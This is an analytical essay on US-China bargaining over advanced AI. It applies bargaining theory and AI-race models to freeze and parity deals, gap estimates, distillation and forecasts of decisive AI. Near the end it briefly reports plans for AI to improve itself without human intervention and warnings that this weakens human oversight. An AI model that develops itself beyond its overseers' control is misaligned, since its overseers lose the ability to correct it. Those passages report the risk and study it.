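At a risk of 0.1, the two sides together need 1.08, more than the total of 1, so no division satisfies both. At 0.2 they need 0.96, and a deal is possible if the leading side accepts slightly less than it holds today. A freeze fails at that risk because it gives the trailing side 0.3 and that side needs 0.32. At 0.3 the freeze works, but parity fails because it gives the leading side 0.5 and that side needs 0.56. Some deal becomes possible at a risk of one in six, the freeze at one in four and parity at three in eight.

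At a risk of 0.2, an observer who asked only about parity would conclude that the trailing side wants a deal more, but one who asked only about the freeze would conclude that the leading side does.

The more the two sides' hopes conflict, the higher the risk of disaster must be before a deal is possible. If the shares that the two sides expect from racing add up to 1.1, a deal becomes possible once the risk passes 9 percent, and if they add up to 1.4, the threshold is 29 percent. These figures assume that both sides see the same risk. A side that sees less danger than its rival will hold out for more.

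A guardrail deal avoids this difficulty because the race still determines who gets what. If the deal removed the entire 0.1 risk, the leading side would expect 0.8 instead of 0.72, and the trailing side would expect 0.4 instead of 0.36. At least one side must be too optimistic, since their shares cannot add up to 1.2, but each has a reason to sign. So governments that disagree about who is winning can still agree to a hotline or a shared safety test.

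### Mutual optimism and shifting power in the theory of war

Political scientists first worked out this kind of bargaining problem for wars. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight when a settlement would spare both of them the costs of war. In one of his examples, two states have to divide $100. Either can go to war instead, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30. But if each is sure that it would win, war is worth $80 to each, and no split of the $100 gives both more than that.

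The historian Geoffrey Blainey had already made a version of this argument, writing in a line Fearon quotes that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength". Blainey attributed such disagreement to national moods and leaders who evade reality. Fearon thought this didn't explain how sensible leaders could also disagree. Two rational people with the same information should reach the same estimate, so if their estimates differ, at least one must know something the other does not. He allowed that less than perfectly rational analysts might also disagree because the question is too complicated for them.

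Either explanation could apply to AI. Developers know things about their unreleased models that foreign governments do not. Analysts who read the same published test results also reach different conclusions about how far behind China is.

Fearon's argument suggests that a government should become less confident when its rival is confident, because the rival may know something it doesn't. If Washington expects 0.8 and learns that Beijing expects 0.4, it should consider what Beijing may have seen before dismissing the figure as propaganda, although Washington has good reason to suspect that it is.

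#### Agreement about the trend is not enough

Fearon also disputed Blainey's suggestion that states are very unlikely to fight when they agree about their relative strength. A state that expects to decline may start a war precisely because both sides can see the decline coming. It fears the settlement it would have to accept once its rival had grown stronger.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) makes this argument using a model similar to the yardstick used here. If a state wins a war with probability *p* and fighting destroys a fraction *d* of what is at stake, war is worth *p* × (1 − *d*) to that state and (1 − *p*) × (1 − *d*) to the other. In Powell's model *d* is a certain loss of part of the prize, while in the yardstick it is the chance of losing everything, but the two are equivalent for a state that cares only about its average outcome.

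In the version with shifting power, the states divide a benefit each round, and either can fight to settle its share permanently. Suppose one state would win with probability 0.7 today but only 0.55 from the next round on, and fighting destroys a tenth of the benefit. If it fights now, it gets an average of 0.63 per round (0.9 × 0.7). If it waits, its rival can demand 0.405 per round (0.9 × 0.45) by threatening to fight, which leaves the declining state 0.595.

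Even if the rival offers everything in the first round, waiting is not worthwhile for a declining state that values each round at more than about 91 percent of the one before. The rival would like to promise not to use its advantage later, but it will have a strong incentive to break that promise, and nobody can enforce it.

A smaller shift would not cause a war. If the declining state's chance fell only to 0.6, waiting would leave it with 0.64 per round, more than it could get by fighting. For a very patient state, Powell's condition for war is that the shift in power multiplied by (1 − *d*) must exceed *d*. The shift must therefore exceed about 0.11 when *d* is 0.1, and 0.25 when *d* is 0.2.

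The same reasoning applies to an AI agreement if we replace fighting with racing. A leading side that expects to lose much of its lead under a deal may prefer to race while it is still ahead, even if the deal looks fair when it is signed. A freeze solves this problem only if it stops the other side from catching up, which is another reason for the United States to want it to cover chips as well as models.

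The trailing side may have its own reason to accept limits on its growth. Fearon notes that a rising state can benefit from restricting the sources of its new strength if this saves it from attack. Similarly, Beijing might accept a cap on chips if it thought Washington would otherwise race at full speed. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's two explanations for war to superintelligence. It argues that the inability to make binding promises, more than hidden information, creates a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

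Powell's work also helps to explain why guardrail deals are the easiest to agree on. He points out that both states would always do better to hold a lottery with the same odds as the war, since they would keep their chances of winning and avoid the destruction. But he worries that the loser would not accept the result. A guardrail deal comes close to such a lottery and depends less on the loser's consent, because the race still settles the outcome. However, each side must still trust a losing rival to keep its safety promises.

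### Why each side may misstate its position

Fearon argues that when a disagreement about who would win prevents a deal, the two governments can't resolve it simply by sharing what they know, because each has too much to gain from misleading the other.

In the example with incompatible hopes, the disaster risk is 0.1 and the trailing side expects a race share of 0.4, so it needs a share above 0.36 to accept a deal. If the leading side could persuade it to expect only 0.2, it would accept anything above 0.18. Similarly, if the trailing side could persuade the leading side to expect 0.6 instead of 0.8, the leading side's minimum would fall from 0.72 to 0.54. Each side knows that the other would make these claims whether or not they were true, so neither has much reason to believe them.

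Fearon finds the same thing in a formal model where one state can announce how strong or determined it is before the other makes a demand. If the state sacrifices and risks nothing by making the announcement, it will say whatever brings the mildest demand, so the other state learns nothing from it. A signal is believable only if it involves a sacrifice or risk that a weaker state would not accept.

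States also have reasons to hide their strength. Fearon gives the example of the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Before it began, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his own side even odds. Japan could not correct the Russians' estimate without revealing plans that depended on secrecy. An AI developer has a similar problem, because explaining in detail why its next model will be better could help a rival build one too.

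Both governments have reasons to overstate or understate the US lead. American officials may want it to look large when they bargain with Beijing, especially since Bessent has argued that the lead makes talks possible, but fragile when they ask for tighter export controls. Beijing may want to look close behind when it argues for equal terms, and further behind when it wants Washington to relax. Public statements from either capital are therefore poor evidence of the race shares the two governments actually expect.

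A released model is better evidence of a developer's capability than a speech, particularly if it is an open-weight model that outsiders can test. But a release proves only that the developer can do at least this well, and it reveals little about what either side is keeping back.

### Whether it is safer to know the gap

Better information about a rival would make a deal easier to find, but it could also make the race more dangerous if no deal follows. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) examined this in *Racing to the Precipice*, using a simple model of teams competing to build the first powerful AI.

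Each team in the model has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to that team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *W* if a rival's AI works. The winner's advantage, *W*, is how much worse off a team is when a rival's AI works than when its own does. Armstrong and colleagues call it enmity.

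When two teams know each other's capabilities, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to the gap between them divided by *W*, up to a maximum of 1. If *W* is 1, a gap of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.2 and an 80 percent chance of disaster. A gap of 0.6 lowers that chance to 40 percent, and a gap of 1 or more lowers it to zero. The leading team takes the most risk when it knows a rival is right behind it, because any caution could let the rival win.

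Armstrong and colleagues compared this with two cases in which the teams know less. With μ at 2 and *W* at 1, their formulas give a 42 percent risk of disaster if each team knows both capabilities, 33 percent if each knows only its own, and zero if neither knows even its own. But knowing less about the rival can also raise the risk. With μ at 1 and *W* at 0.5, the risk is 56 percent when each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent when each knows both.

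If this model is right, the disaster risk in the yardstick should depend on the gap. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rival's progress cuts the leading side's race share from 0.8 to 0.6 and raises the disaster risk from 0.1 to 0.3 because both sides know how close they are. The value of racing would fall from 0.72 to 0.42 for the leading side, so it would accept parity. For the trailing side, the value of racing would rise from 0.18 to 0.28, which is still less than it would get from parity or from a freeze that gave it 0.3. A narrowing gap can therefore make both sides want a deal that the leading side used to refuse.

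Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, extend the model to races in which the better performer can lose through bad luck. This happens less often when *m*, which they call decisiveness, is higher. A state's odds of winning are *e* (about 2.72) raised to the product of *m* and its lead in performance. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52 percent of the time if *m* is 1, 65 percent if it is 6, and more than 99 percent if it is 50.

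In one paper's model of a race between states, learning a rival's capability has two opposite effects. Some states discover that they are far apart and compete less, while others discover that they are close and cut back sharply on safety. In a less decisive race the first effect is stronger, so public knowledge is safer than private knowledge. In a very decisive race, where a small lead is almost sure to win, the second effect is stronger. In the plotted case, with *W* at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, the change comes when *m* is about 6. The paper's examples include American overestimates of Soviet missile strength in the 1950s, which led to a rapid build-up against a lead that did not exist.

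Whether the two governments should publish their progress depends on whether a small lead would be enough to dominate, which is where Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum disagree with the advocates of racing. Accurate news of a close race would be dangerous if a lead of a few months could be decisive, as some people in both capitals may believe, but it would help if luck and slow deployment matter more than a small lead.

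Hostility also matters. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a trailing state that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. This model and the one in *Racing to the Precipice* both suggest that the moment of catching up can be dangerous.

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can hinder the trust an agreement needs. Mutual optimism lasts longest when neither side can check its forecast. Governments that kept secrets from each other might run a somewhat safer race but miss the deal that would have ended it.

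### How far behind China is

Estimates from 2026 of the US lead over China in AI range from a couple of weeks to about eight months, depending on what the analysts compared and when. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into a single capability index, reports that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Its figures for individual Chinese models run to the end of 2025.

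The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar figure for a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. It tested the model in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). The comparison leaves out any models that American and Chinese developers had not yet publicly released.

Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced on 16 July 2026, cast doubt on these estimates. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) says its release reset the race overnight. The model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, then the leading American models, in front-end coding tests by the evaluator Arena. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* puts the remaining gap at a couple of weeks.

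Moonshot's own results were more mixed. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat the older American model Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. A reader could use the same tests to argue that China was ahead of one leading American developer and well behind another.

The United States had a clearer lead in tests of hacking ability. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a CAISI comparison in which both countries' models have improved at cyber tasks since early 2025, but the Chinese models have consistently been behind. The evidence on Kimi K3 itself is weaker, because CAISI estimated its overall cyber score from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. American developers have released newer models since July, so none of these comparisons describes the gap in December exactly.

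#### Whether the gap is closing

Two measures of how far openly available models lag have moved in opposite directions. According to The Decoder, a British government institute estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports that open models were four months behind closed ones on Epoch AI's index in early 2026, up from the three months Epoch found the previous October. That one-month change is too small to show a trend. The best open models are mostly Chinese and the best closed ones American, but neither measure compares the two countries directly.

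The choice of scale can also reverse the answer. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), which covers Stanford University's AI Index, put the two countries' top models 2.7 percent apart and described the gap as largely closed. Differences in test scores tend to shrink as models approach full marks. CAISI instead compares models by their odds of solving a task, and every 400 points on its scale represents a tenfold increase in those odds.

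Suppose that a Chinese model solves 50 percent of the tasks on a test and an American one solves 80 percent. A year later, their successors solve 90 and 99 percent. The difference in scores has fallen from 30 points to 9, which looks like rapid catching up. But the American model's odds of success have risen from four times the Chinese model's (4 to 1 versus 1 to 1) to eleven times (99 to 1 versus 9 to 1). On a scale like CAISI's, the gap has grown from about 240 points to more than 400. An official in Beijing could correctly cite the shrinking gap in scores, while one in Washington could correctly cite the growing gap in odds.

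Neither scale measures the share of the benefit that a country would end up with, which is the quantity the yardstick is based on. A seven-month lag might matter little if AI spreads slowly through the economy, but a great deal if decisive AI is close. The Stanford report also gives the two countries different reasons to be confident. The United States had 50 models to China's 30 and $285.9 billion of private investment, while China produced 41 percent of the top papers.

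### Chips and copying

Chip production suggests a much larger gap than test results do. McGuire estimated Huawei's 2026 output of AI computing power at no more than about 4 percent of Nvidia's.

American export controls worsen China's shortage of advanced chips, and Washington announced further restrictions on 16 November 2026. An American official who thinks computing power will decide the race has reason to expect the US lead to grow. A Chinese official can answer that Chinese models are only months behind despite the shortage, so chips must matter less than Washington thinks.

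One way to do more with fewer chips is distillation, in which developers use a strong model's answers to train a weaker one. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents and found that the practice had spread from academic experiments to industry (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to further train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation is attractive because developers can use the answer to one expensive query repeatedly.

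Sources disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Nobody has measured how much each factor contributed. Both sides also have an interest in their answer, because the American explanation supports tighter controls and the Chinese one credits Chinese engineers.

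The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If China narrowed the gap mainly through distillation, it can follow closely but will find it hard to overtake, because it needs a stronger American model to learn from. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. Under this explanation, Washington could hope to widen the gap by restricting access to American models. If China narrowed it mainly through its own engineering, such restrictions would achieve less and the gap might keep closing.

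The effect of export controls on Beijing's interest in a deal also depends on whether Beijing expects them to work. If both governments expected the November restrictions to work, both would expect the US lead to grow, and Beijing would want a freeze. Washington would have less reason to agree to one while its pressure was succeeding, unless it feared a disaster. If Washington expected the restrictions to work but Beijing expected to get around them through distillation and its own chips, neither would want a freeze.

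### What the two sides say they expect

Americans disagree about whether China has caught up. In August, after the release of Kimi K3, Trump said the United States was ahead "by a lot". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said CAISI's tests showed that the model was still behind the leading American ones. Axios reported that American policymakers had earlier taken comfort in estimates that put China six to 12 months behind. But Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled his report "China has caught up in frontier AI". The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce quotes him as arguing that Kimi K3 had overturned the conventional view that China lagged by six to eight months.

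These claims are mostly about the present, but the case for a freeze depends on the trend. An American who thinks the US lead is comfortable but steadily shrinking has a reason to want a freeze, while one who believes that China has nearly caught up but will now stall does not. The US official who blamed distillation accepted that the gap had narrowed, which would be an argument for a freeze if Washington saw no way to stop the narrowing. The new chip restrictions suggest that Washington thinks it can still influence the trend.

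There is less evidence of what Beijing expects. The Foreign Ministry's phrase "two leading AI powers" and state media's talk of American anxiety suggest confidence, but a government seeking equal terms would also say such things. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and made no firm commitment to restrict it, according to a US official cited by Reuters. That position would make sense if Beijing expects distillation to keep helping China, but equally if it dislikes making concessions.

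If both governments mean their confident statements, they are in the corner of the table where neither wants a freeze. If they also think the risk of disaster is low, there may be no way to divide the benefits that both would accept. They could still agree to something like the incident channel of September 2026, because Washington and Beijing could set it up without agreeing on who was winning. Two governments that agreed about the trend but saw little danger could have reached the same modest result, so the channel alone does not show what Washington or Beijing expects.

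## How soon each side expects decisive AI

A country's lead matters most when decisive AI arrives. A government weighing a freeze therefore has to compare the time left before then with the time the trailing side needs to catch up.

CAISI estimated in the spring that the US lead was eight months. If China narrowed that lead by four months each year, an invented figure, it would catch up in two years.

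| Decisive AI arrives in | US lead at that point |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 months |
| 2 years | None |
| 3 years | None, and China is 4 months ahead if the trend has continued |

Two officials could agree on the size of today's gap and how fast it is closing, yet disagree about whether the lead will last long enough, because they expect decisive AI at different times. The speed at which the gap closes matters as much as when decisive AI arrives. If China closed an eight-month gap by only two months a year, it would need four years to catch up, and the United States would still be two months ahead after three.

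### When progress speeds up

When progress speeds up, a lag of the same number of months becomes a larger gap in capability. METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, tracked a single score combining many tests in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the assessment, the score rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year from then on. A rival eight months behind on the same path would trail by about 10 points at the old pace and about 19 at the new one.

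A shrinking lag in months can also mislead. If a rival stayed exactly 10 points behind the leader, its lag would shrink from eight months to about four, even though it had not narrowed that gap.

The effect of faster progress on how soon China catches up depends on which country speeds up. To close the gap by four months a year, China must make 16 months of progress while the United States makes 12. If only American progress ran 1.9 times as fast, the United States would make almost 23 months of progress a year, measured at the old pace, and its lead would grow by about seven months a year. If both countries sped up equally, China would catch up in about one year instead of two. METR measured only one American company, so its figures do not show whether one country or both are speeding up.

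### How time horizons affect a freeze

We can include this in the yardstick by making each side's race share depend on when it expects decisive AI. Suppose the United States would get a share of 0.8 if decisive AI came in one year, while it was still four months ahead, and 0.5 if it came in three years. For simplicity, we ignore the possibility that China would have overtaken the United States by then. A freeze again gives the United States 0.7 and China 0.3, and the disaster risk is 0.1.

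| Side and its time horizon | Expected race share | Value of racing | Share under a freeze | Wants the freeze? | Disaster risk above which it wants the freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 1 year | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.7 | No | 12.5% |
| US, 3 years | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.7 | Yes | Any |
| China, 1 year | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.3 | Yes | Any |
| China, 3 years | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.3 | No | 40% |

If Washington expects decisive AI in one year and Beijing expects it in three, both refuse the freeze, because Washington expects to be ahead when it arrives and Beijing expects to have caught up by then. If Washington expects it in three years and Beijing in one, both want the freeze.

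When both governments expect decisive AI equally soon, only one of them wants the freeze. China wants it if they expect decisive AI in one year, and the United States does if they expect it in three. The same eight-month gap, closing at the same rate, can therefore make either country the more willing one.

A high enough risk of disaster again overrides these calculations, though a United States with a one-year horizon would accept an agreement at a lower risk than a China with a three-year horizon. Other terms could win both governments over at a lower risk. The shares of the benefits they expect from racing add up to 1.3, so some division of the benefits suits both once they put the risk above 23 percent.

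A government that expects decisive AI next year may also see more danger, because it has less time to make the AI safe. If this raised Washington's estimate of the risk from 0.1 to 0.2, racing would be worth 0.64 to it, and it would accept the freeze despite expecting to win. A short horizon can therefore make the leading side either more or less willing to accept a freeze.

The less patient a government is, the more attractive it finds immediate concessions, though patience does not affect its choice between a race and a deal that deliver benefits at the same time. If a government values each year's benefits at 80 percent of the previous year's, it counts a gain one year away at 0.8 of its full value and a gain three years away at about 0.51. At that rate, tariff relief worth 0.07 to Beijing today would make up for losing about 0.09 of the benefits of decisive AI if they were one year away,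 and about 0.14 if they were three years away.

### What countries earn while they wait

Both countries profit from ordinary AI before anyone builds decisive AI. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the American research organisation RAND, includes these earlier returns in a game model of the race. The game ends with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks.

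In each round, each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated pace with less attention to reducing risk. The country that reaches AGI first gets *A*, and the other gets *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c* when AGI arrives, because hurried development makes AGI more dangerous.

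If the countries choose only once, a country that accelerates while its rival holds back gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than the loss, and a stag hunt if the loss is larger.

Over many rounds, the time horizon matters as well. Let *p* be the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, which makes the average wait 1/(1 − *p*) rounds. In a round without AGI, each country earns *C* if both hold back, and a country that accelerates alone earns *F*. If the countries choose a pace at the start and keep to it, restraint is stable when

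((1 − *p*) / *p*) × ((0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*) < *C* − *F*.

Suppose a round is a year, *A* is 10, *B* is 2, *x* is 0.25 and *c* is 1. Accelerating alone then brings a net gain of 1 if AGI arrives that year. If careful development earns 1 in each year before AGI arrives and accelerating alone earns 0.8, restraint is stable only when *p* is above five in six, which means an average wait of more than six years.

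If accelerating alone also earns more than restraint in the meantime, for example because *F* is 1.2 instead of 0.8, no value of *p* makes restraint stable, however long the wait. The threat of retaliation can make it stable. Suppose each country holds back until the other accelerates, after which both accelerate permanently and earn 0.8 a year each. Restraint is then stable if the average wait is longer than two years, because the losses from retaliation have time to outweigh the gain from cheating.

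Abraham and colleagues assume that the two countries are equal and share the same beliefs, so their model alone cannot show which wants an agreement more. But we can give each country its own horizon. For example, the United States might expect AGI in two years on average, and China in ten. In the version with fixed choices and *F* at 0.8, the United States would then accelerate even if China held back, while China would hold back if the United States did, so the side with the shorter horizon would be the obstacle to an agreement.

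Mutual restraint in the RAND model gives each country an even chance of reaching AGI first, as a parity deal would. This is why the model's result differs from the earlier example, where a China with a long horizon refuses a freeze.

The chance of AGI is also the same in every round of the model, though Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that it may rise as knowledge accumulates. If it does, a deal that was stable when AGI seemed ten years away could collapse as AGI came closer.

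### Slowing down to the speed of safety research

The danger may also change over time. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND model, Root (2026) finds that risks that accumulate could create conditions for cooperation. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examine a danger that depends on how far AI is ahead of safety research. They wrote it after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for slower AI development so that safety work could catch up.

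Their model has two competing firms. Each can develop AI at any speed from 0, a pause, to 1, full speed, and can change its speed at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or society's readiness, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and this risk never falls as the more capable firm moves further above the threshold. If that firm pauses while above the threshold, the danger continues until the threshold catches up with its existing AI.

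A firm's profits grow at a rate *α* as its own capability rises and shrink at a rate *β* as its rival's capability rises. Since *α* is larger than *β*, both firms' profits grow when they advance together.

#### Racing and pacing

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour, racing and pacing. Under racing, both firms always develop at full speed. Under pacing, the firm that is behind develops at full speed until it catches up, while the leader advances to a chosen distance above the safety threshold and then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. Once the firms are level with each other and with the threshold, both move at the speed of safety research.

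The leader may stop immediately, later or never. If safety research is far behind, the leader prefers to hold on to its advantage and keep racing, because waiting for the research would take too long and the danger would continue throughout. A follower that slows down also gives the leader less reason to stop.

Which pattern is stable depends on what the paper calls the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make a race as harmful as the actual, changing risk does. Racing instead of pacing raises a firm's speed by 1 − *g*. If its rival speeds up too, the firm's profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), and the extra growth is worth the danger when the effective hazard is below that level. If the rival will race whatever the firm does, slowing down reduces the firm's profit growth by (1 − *g*)*α*, so it takes a greater hazard to make the firm stop racing. The table shows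 the ranges when *α* is 2 and *β* is 1.

| What is stable | Effective hazard if safety moves at half of full speed | Effective hazard if safety moves at nine-tenths of full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Racing, but not lasting joint pacing | Below 0.5 | Below 0.1 |
| Both racing and pacing | 0.5 to 1 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Pacing, but not racing | Above 1 | Above 0.2 |

In the middle range, two firms can keep racing even though both would prefer to stop. In one of the paper's examples, the effective hazard is 0.9 and safety moves at half speed. Firms that start level at the safety threshold each get 0.40 if they pace together and about 0.34 if they race, measured against their initial profits. But a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets 0.3396, slightly less than the 0.3448 it gets from racing, so it needs some assurance that its rival will stop racing too.

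#### Patience, safety progress and hidden models

Faster safety research makes pacing easier, because a firm that moves no faster than safety research gives up less growth. When safety moves at nine-tenths of full speed, a fifth of the hazard is enough to support pacing. Patience also helps if the risk grows with distance above the threshold, because a patient firm gives more weight to the high risks late in a race. If the risk is the same at every distance above the threshold, patience doesn't affect which pattern is stable.

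Secrecy makes pacing harder. In one version of the model, a firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys an AI system, some time after building it. A firm can then race in secret and keep the lead it has gained when its rival finds out. Openness does not help if the risk is too low to support pacing, and pacing survives any delay if the risk is high enough. Between those levels, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. Using the values from the last example, the longest delay it can survive is about 0.61 of the model's unit of time at a constant hazard of 0.9, but only about 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6. Rivals that see less danger therefore need to be much more open with each other to sustain pacing.

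#### From firms to governments

Fudenberg and Koh say only that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Governments may care more than firms about their relative position, which would bring *β* closer to *α*. If *β* were 1.8 and safety moved at half speed, pacing would be possible at hazards of 0.1 and above, instead of 0.5 and above, because two governments that advanced together would gain little. But racing would still be stable up to a hazard of 1. Intense rivalry would therefore create more situations in which either racing or pacing could last, and in which diplomacy could determine the outcome.

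The model also assumes that disaster costs a firm nothing except its profits. A government that counted the wider harm would find pacing easier.

A more serious problem is that the model does not include decisive AI. The leader's profits grow with its capability, but it never wins permanently. A government that expected a permanent victory within a year would have a reason to race that the model leaves out. Under the pacing profile, the leader waits while its rival catches up, so Washington would have to accept a result close to parity. In the model, it has a reason to do so only if the danger is high enough.

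### American forecasts and official statements

Some American forecasts became much shorter during 2026. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their expectations had hardly changed. At the time, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish forecaster at the AI Futures Project, gave even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. By this they mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on its AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

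Less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that this would probably happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They had moved most of the way from the earlier table's three-year horizon to its one-year horizon.

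The METR assessment was their main reason. METR estimated that the test scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the speed-up. The speed-up added 0.9 of the old pace, and 80 percent of that is about 0.7, so Lifland and colleagues concluded that progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. Even Kokotajlo had earlier forecast less than a 4 percent chance of so large an effect by November.

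The result depends partly on METR's assumptions. 凤凰网 reports that the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how the difficulty of the test questions was estimated. Lifland and colleagues used several methods to forecast when the superhuman researcher would arrive, with central dates from February 2027 to the middle of 2028. A government that expected to lose its lead within two years would treat those two dates very differently.

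These are private forecasts, but they have reached people in government. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, written for the federal technology news site Nextgov, Croxton (2026) reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. That report is weak evidence of what the president or his advisers expect.

American officials have said more about what kind of AI contest they see than about when it will be decided. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) contrasts the Biden administration, which treated AI as a race that a country could lead but not necessarily win, with the Trump administration, whose AI Action Plan of July 2025 is subtitled "Winning the Race". *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) summarises American thinking as the belief that the first nation to reach true superintelligence wins everything. Winning implies that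 the race will end, but neither account gives an official date for that.

Some of the administration's aims would also make sense if it expected decisive AI to take longer. Werbach quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, who described the goal as having American models on American hardware do as much of the world's AI work as possible. Such market share takes years to build and would bring profits even if decisive AI were far away.

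Some Americans who expect decisive AI soon still want a deal. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement because they do not think companies are on course to make it safe. They add that if American companies trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the method and perhaps the model itself. A government that believed this would expect to lose its lead even if decisive AI were only a year away. If theft cut the American race share from 0.8 to 0.5, racing would be worth 0.45 to Washington, and Washington would want the freeze.

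### What Chinese policy and laboratories suggest

Chinese policy emphasises putting AI to use. VandeHei reports that Beijing aims to integrate AI across 90 percent of the economy by 2030, and that the five-year plan released in March 2026 mentions AI 52 times, about five times as often as the previous one. Werbach wrote in November 2025 that AGI was less central to leading Chinese developers' thinking and China treated AI as a means to other ends. The government's AI+ policy, for example, describes it as an engine of economic development.

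Kulacki (2025), in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, gives a similar account from an expert at a leading Chinese university. The expert said there was some interest in AGI in China, and the largest companies were pursuing it, but it was not driving Communist Party policy or most investment. This is one unnamed person's view, and it is now a year old. More recently, the Chinese scholar Jiang Yuhao argued that heavy spending on AI had done little for productivity outside the technology industry (reported in ChinaTechNews, *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026).

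A 2030 target for AI adoption is only modest evidence of a long horizon. A government that expected decisive AI next year might still want its factories to adopt today's models. In the RAND model, adoption brings interim returns, which a country can collect whatever it believes about AGI.

China has practical reasons to prefer a longer contest. VandeHei cites an estimate that China will add almost six times as much electricity-generating capacity as the United States over the next five years. China also installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. These strengths will matter more if decisive AI takes years to arrive, while the American lead in chips and frontier models matters most if it arrives soon.

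Chinese companies also aim to build more than ordinary applications. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented a roadmap to superintelligence in which AI would eventually improve itself. By June 2026 Chinese developers were trying to catch up with Anthropic in self-improving AI, according to *China races against US for AI’s holy grail* (Chow, 2026). In September 2026 researchers from leading Chinese universities and technology companies published "The Last AI Built by Humans", a report that CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026) describes as a five-stage plan for AI to improve without human intervention.

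The most recent statements are stronger still. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reported in November that Tang Jie, co-founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai (Zhipu), regards self-improvement as a critical path to AGI and warns that it creates new risks for human oversight. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) notes that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls the idea of self-improving AI "very plain". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but are not yet convinced that superintelligence will follow. If so, they may expect rapid progress without expecting it to give one country a permanent advantage.

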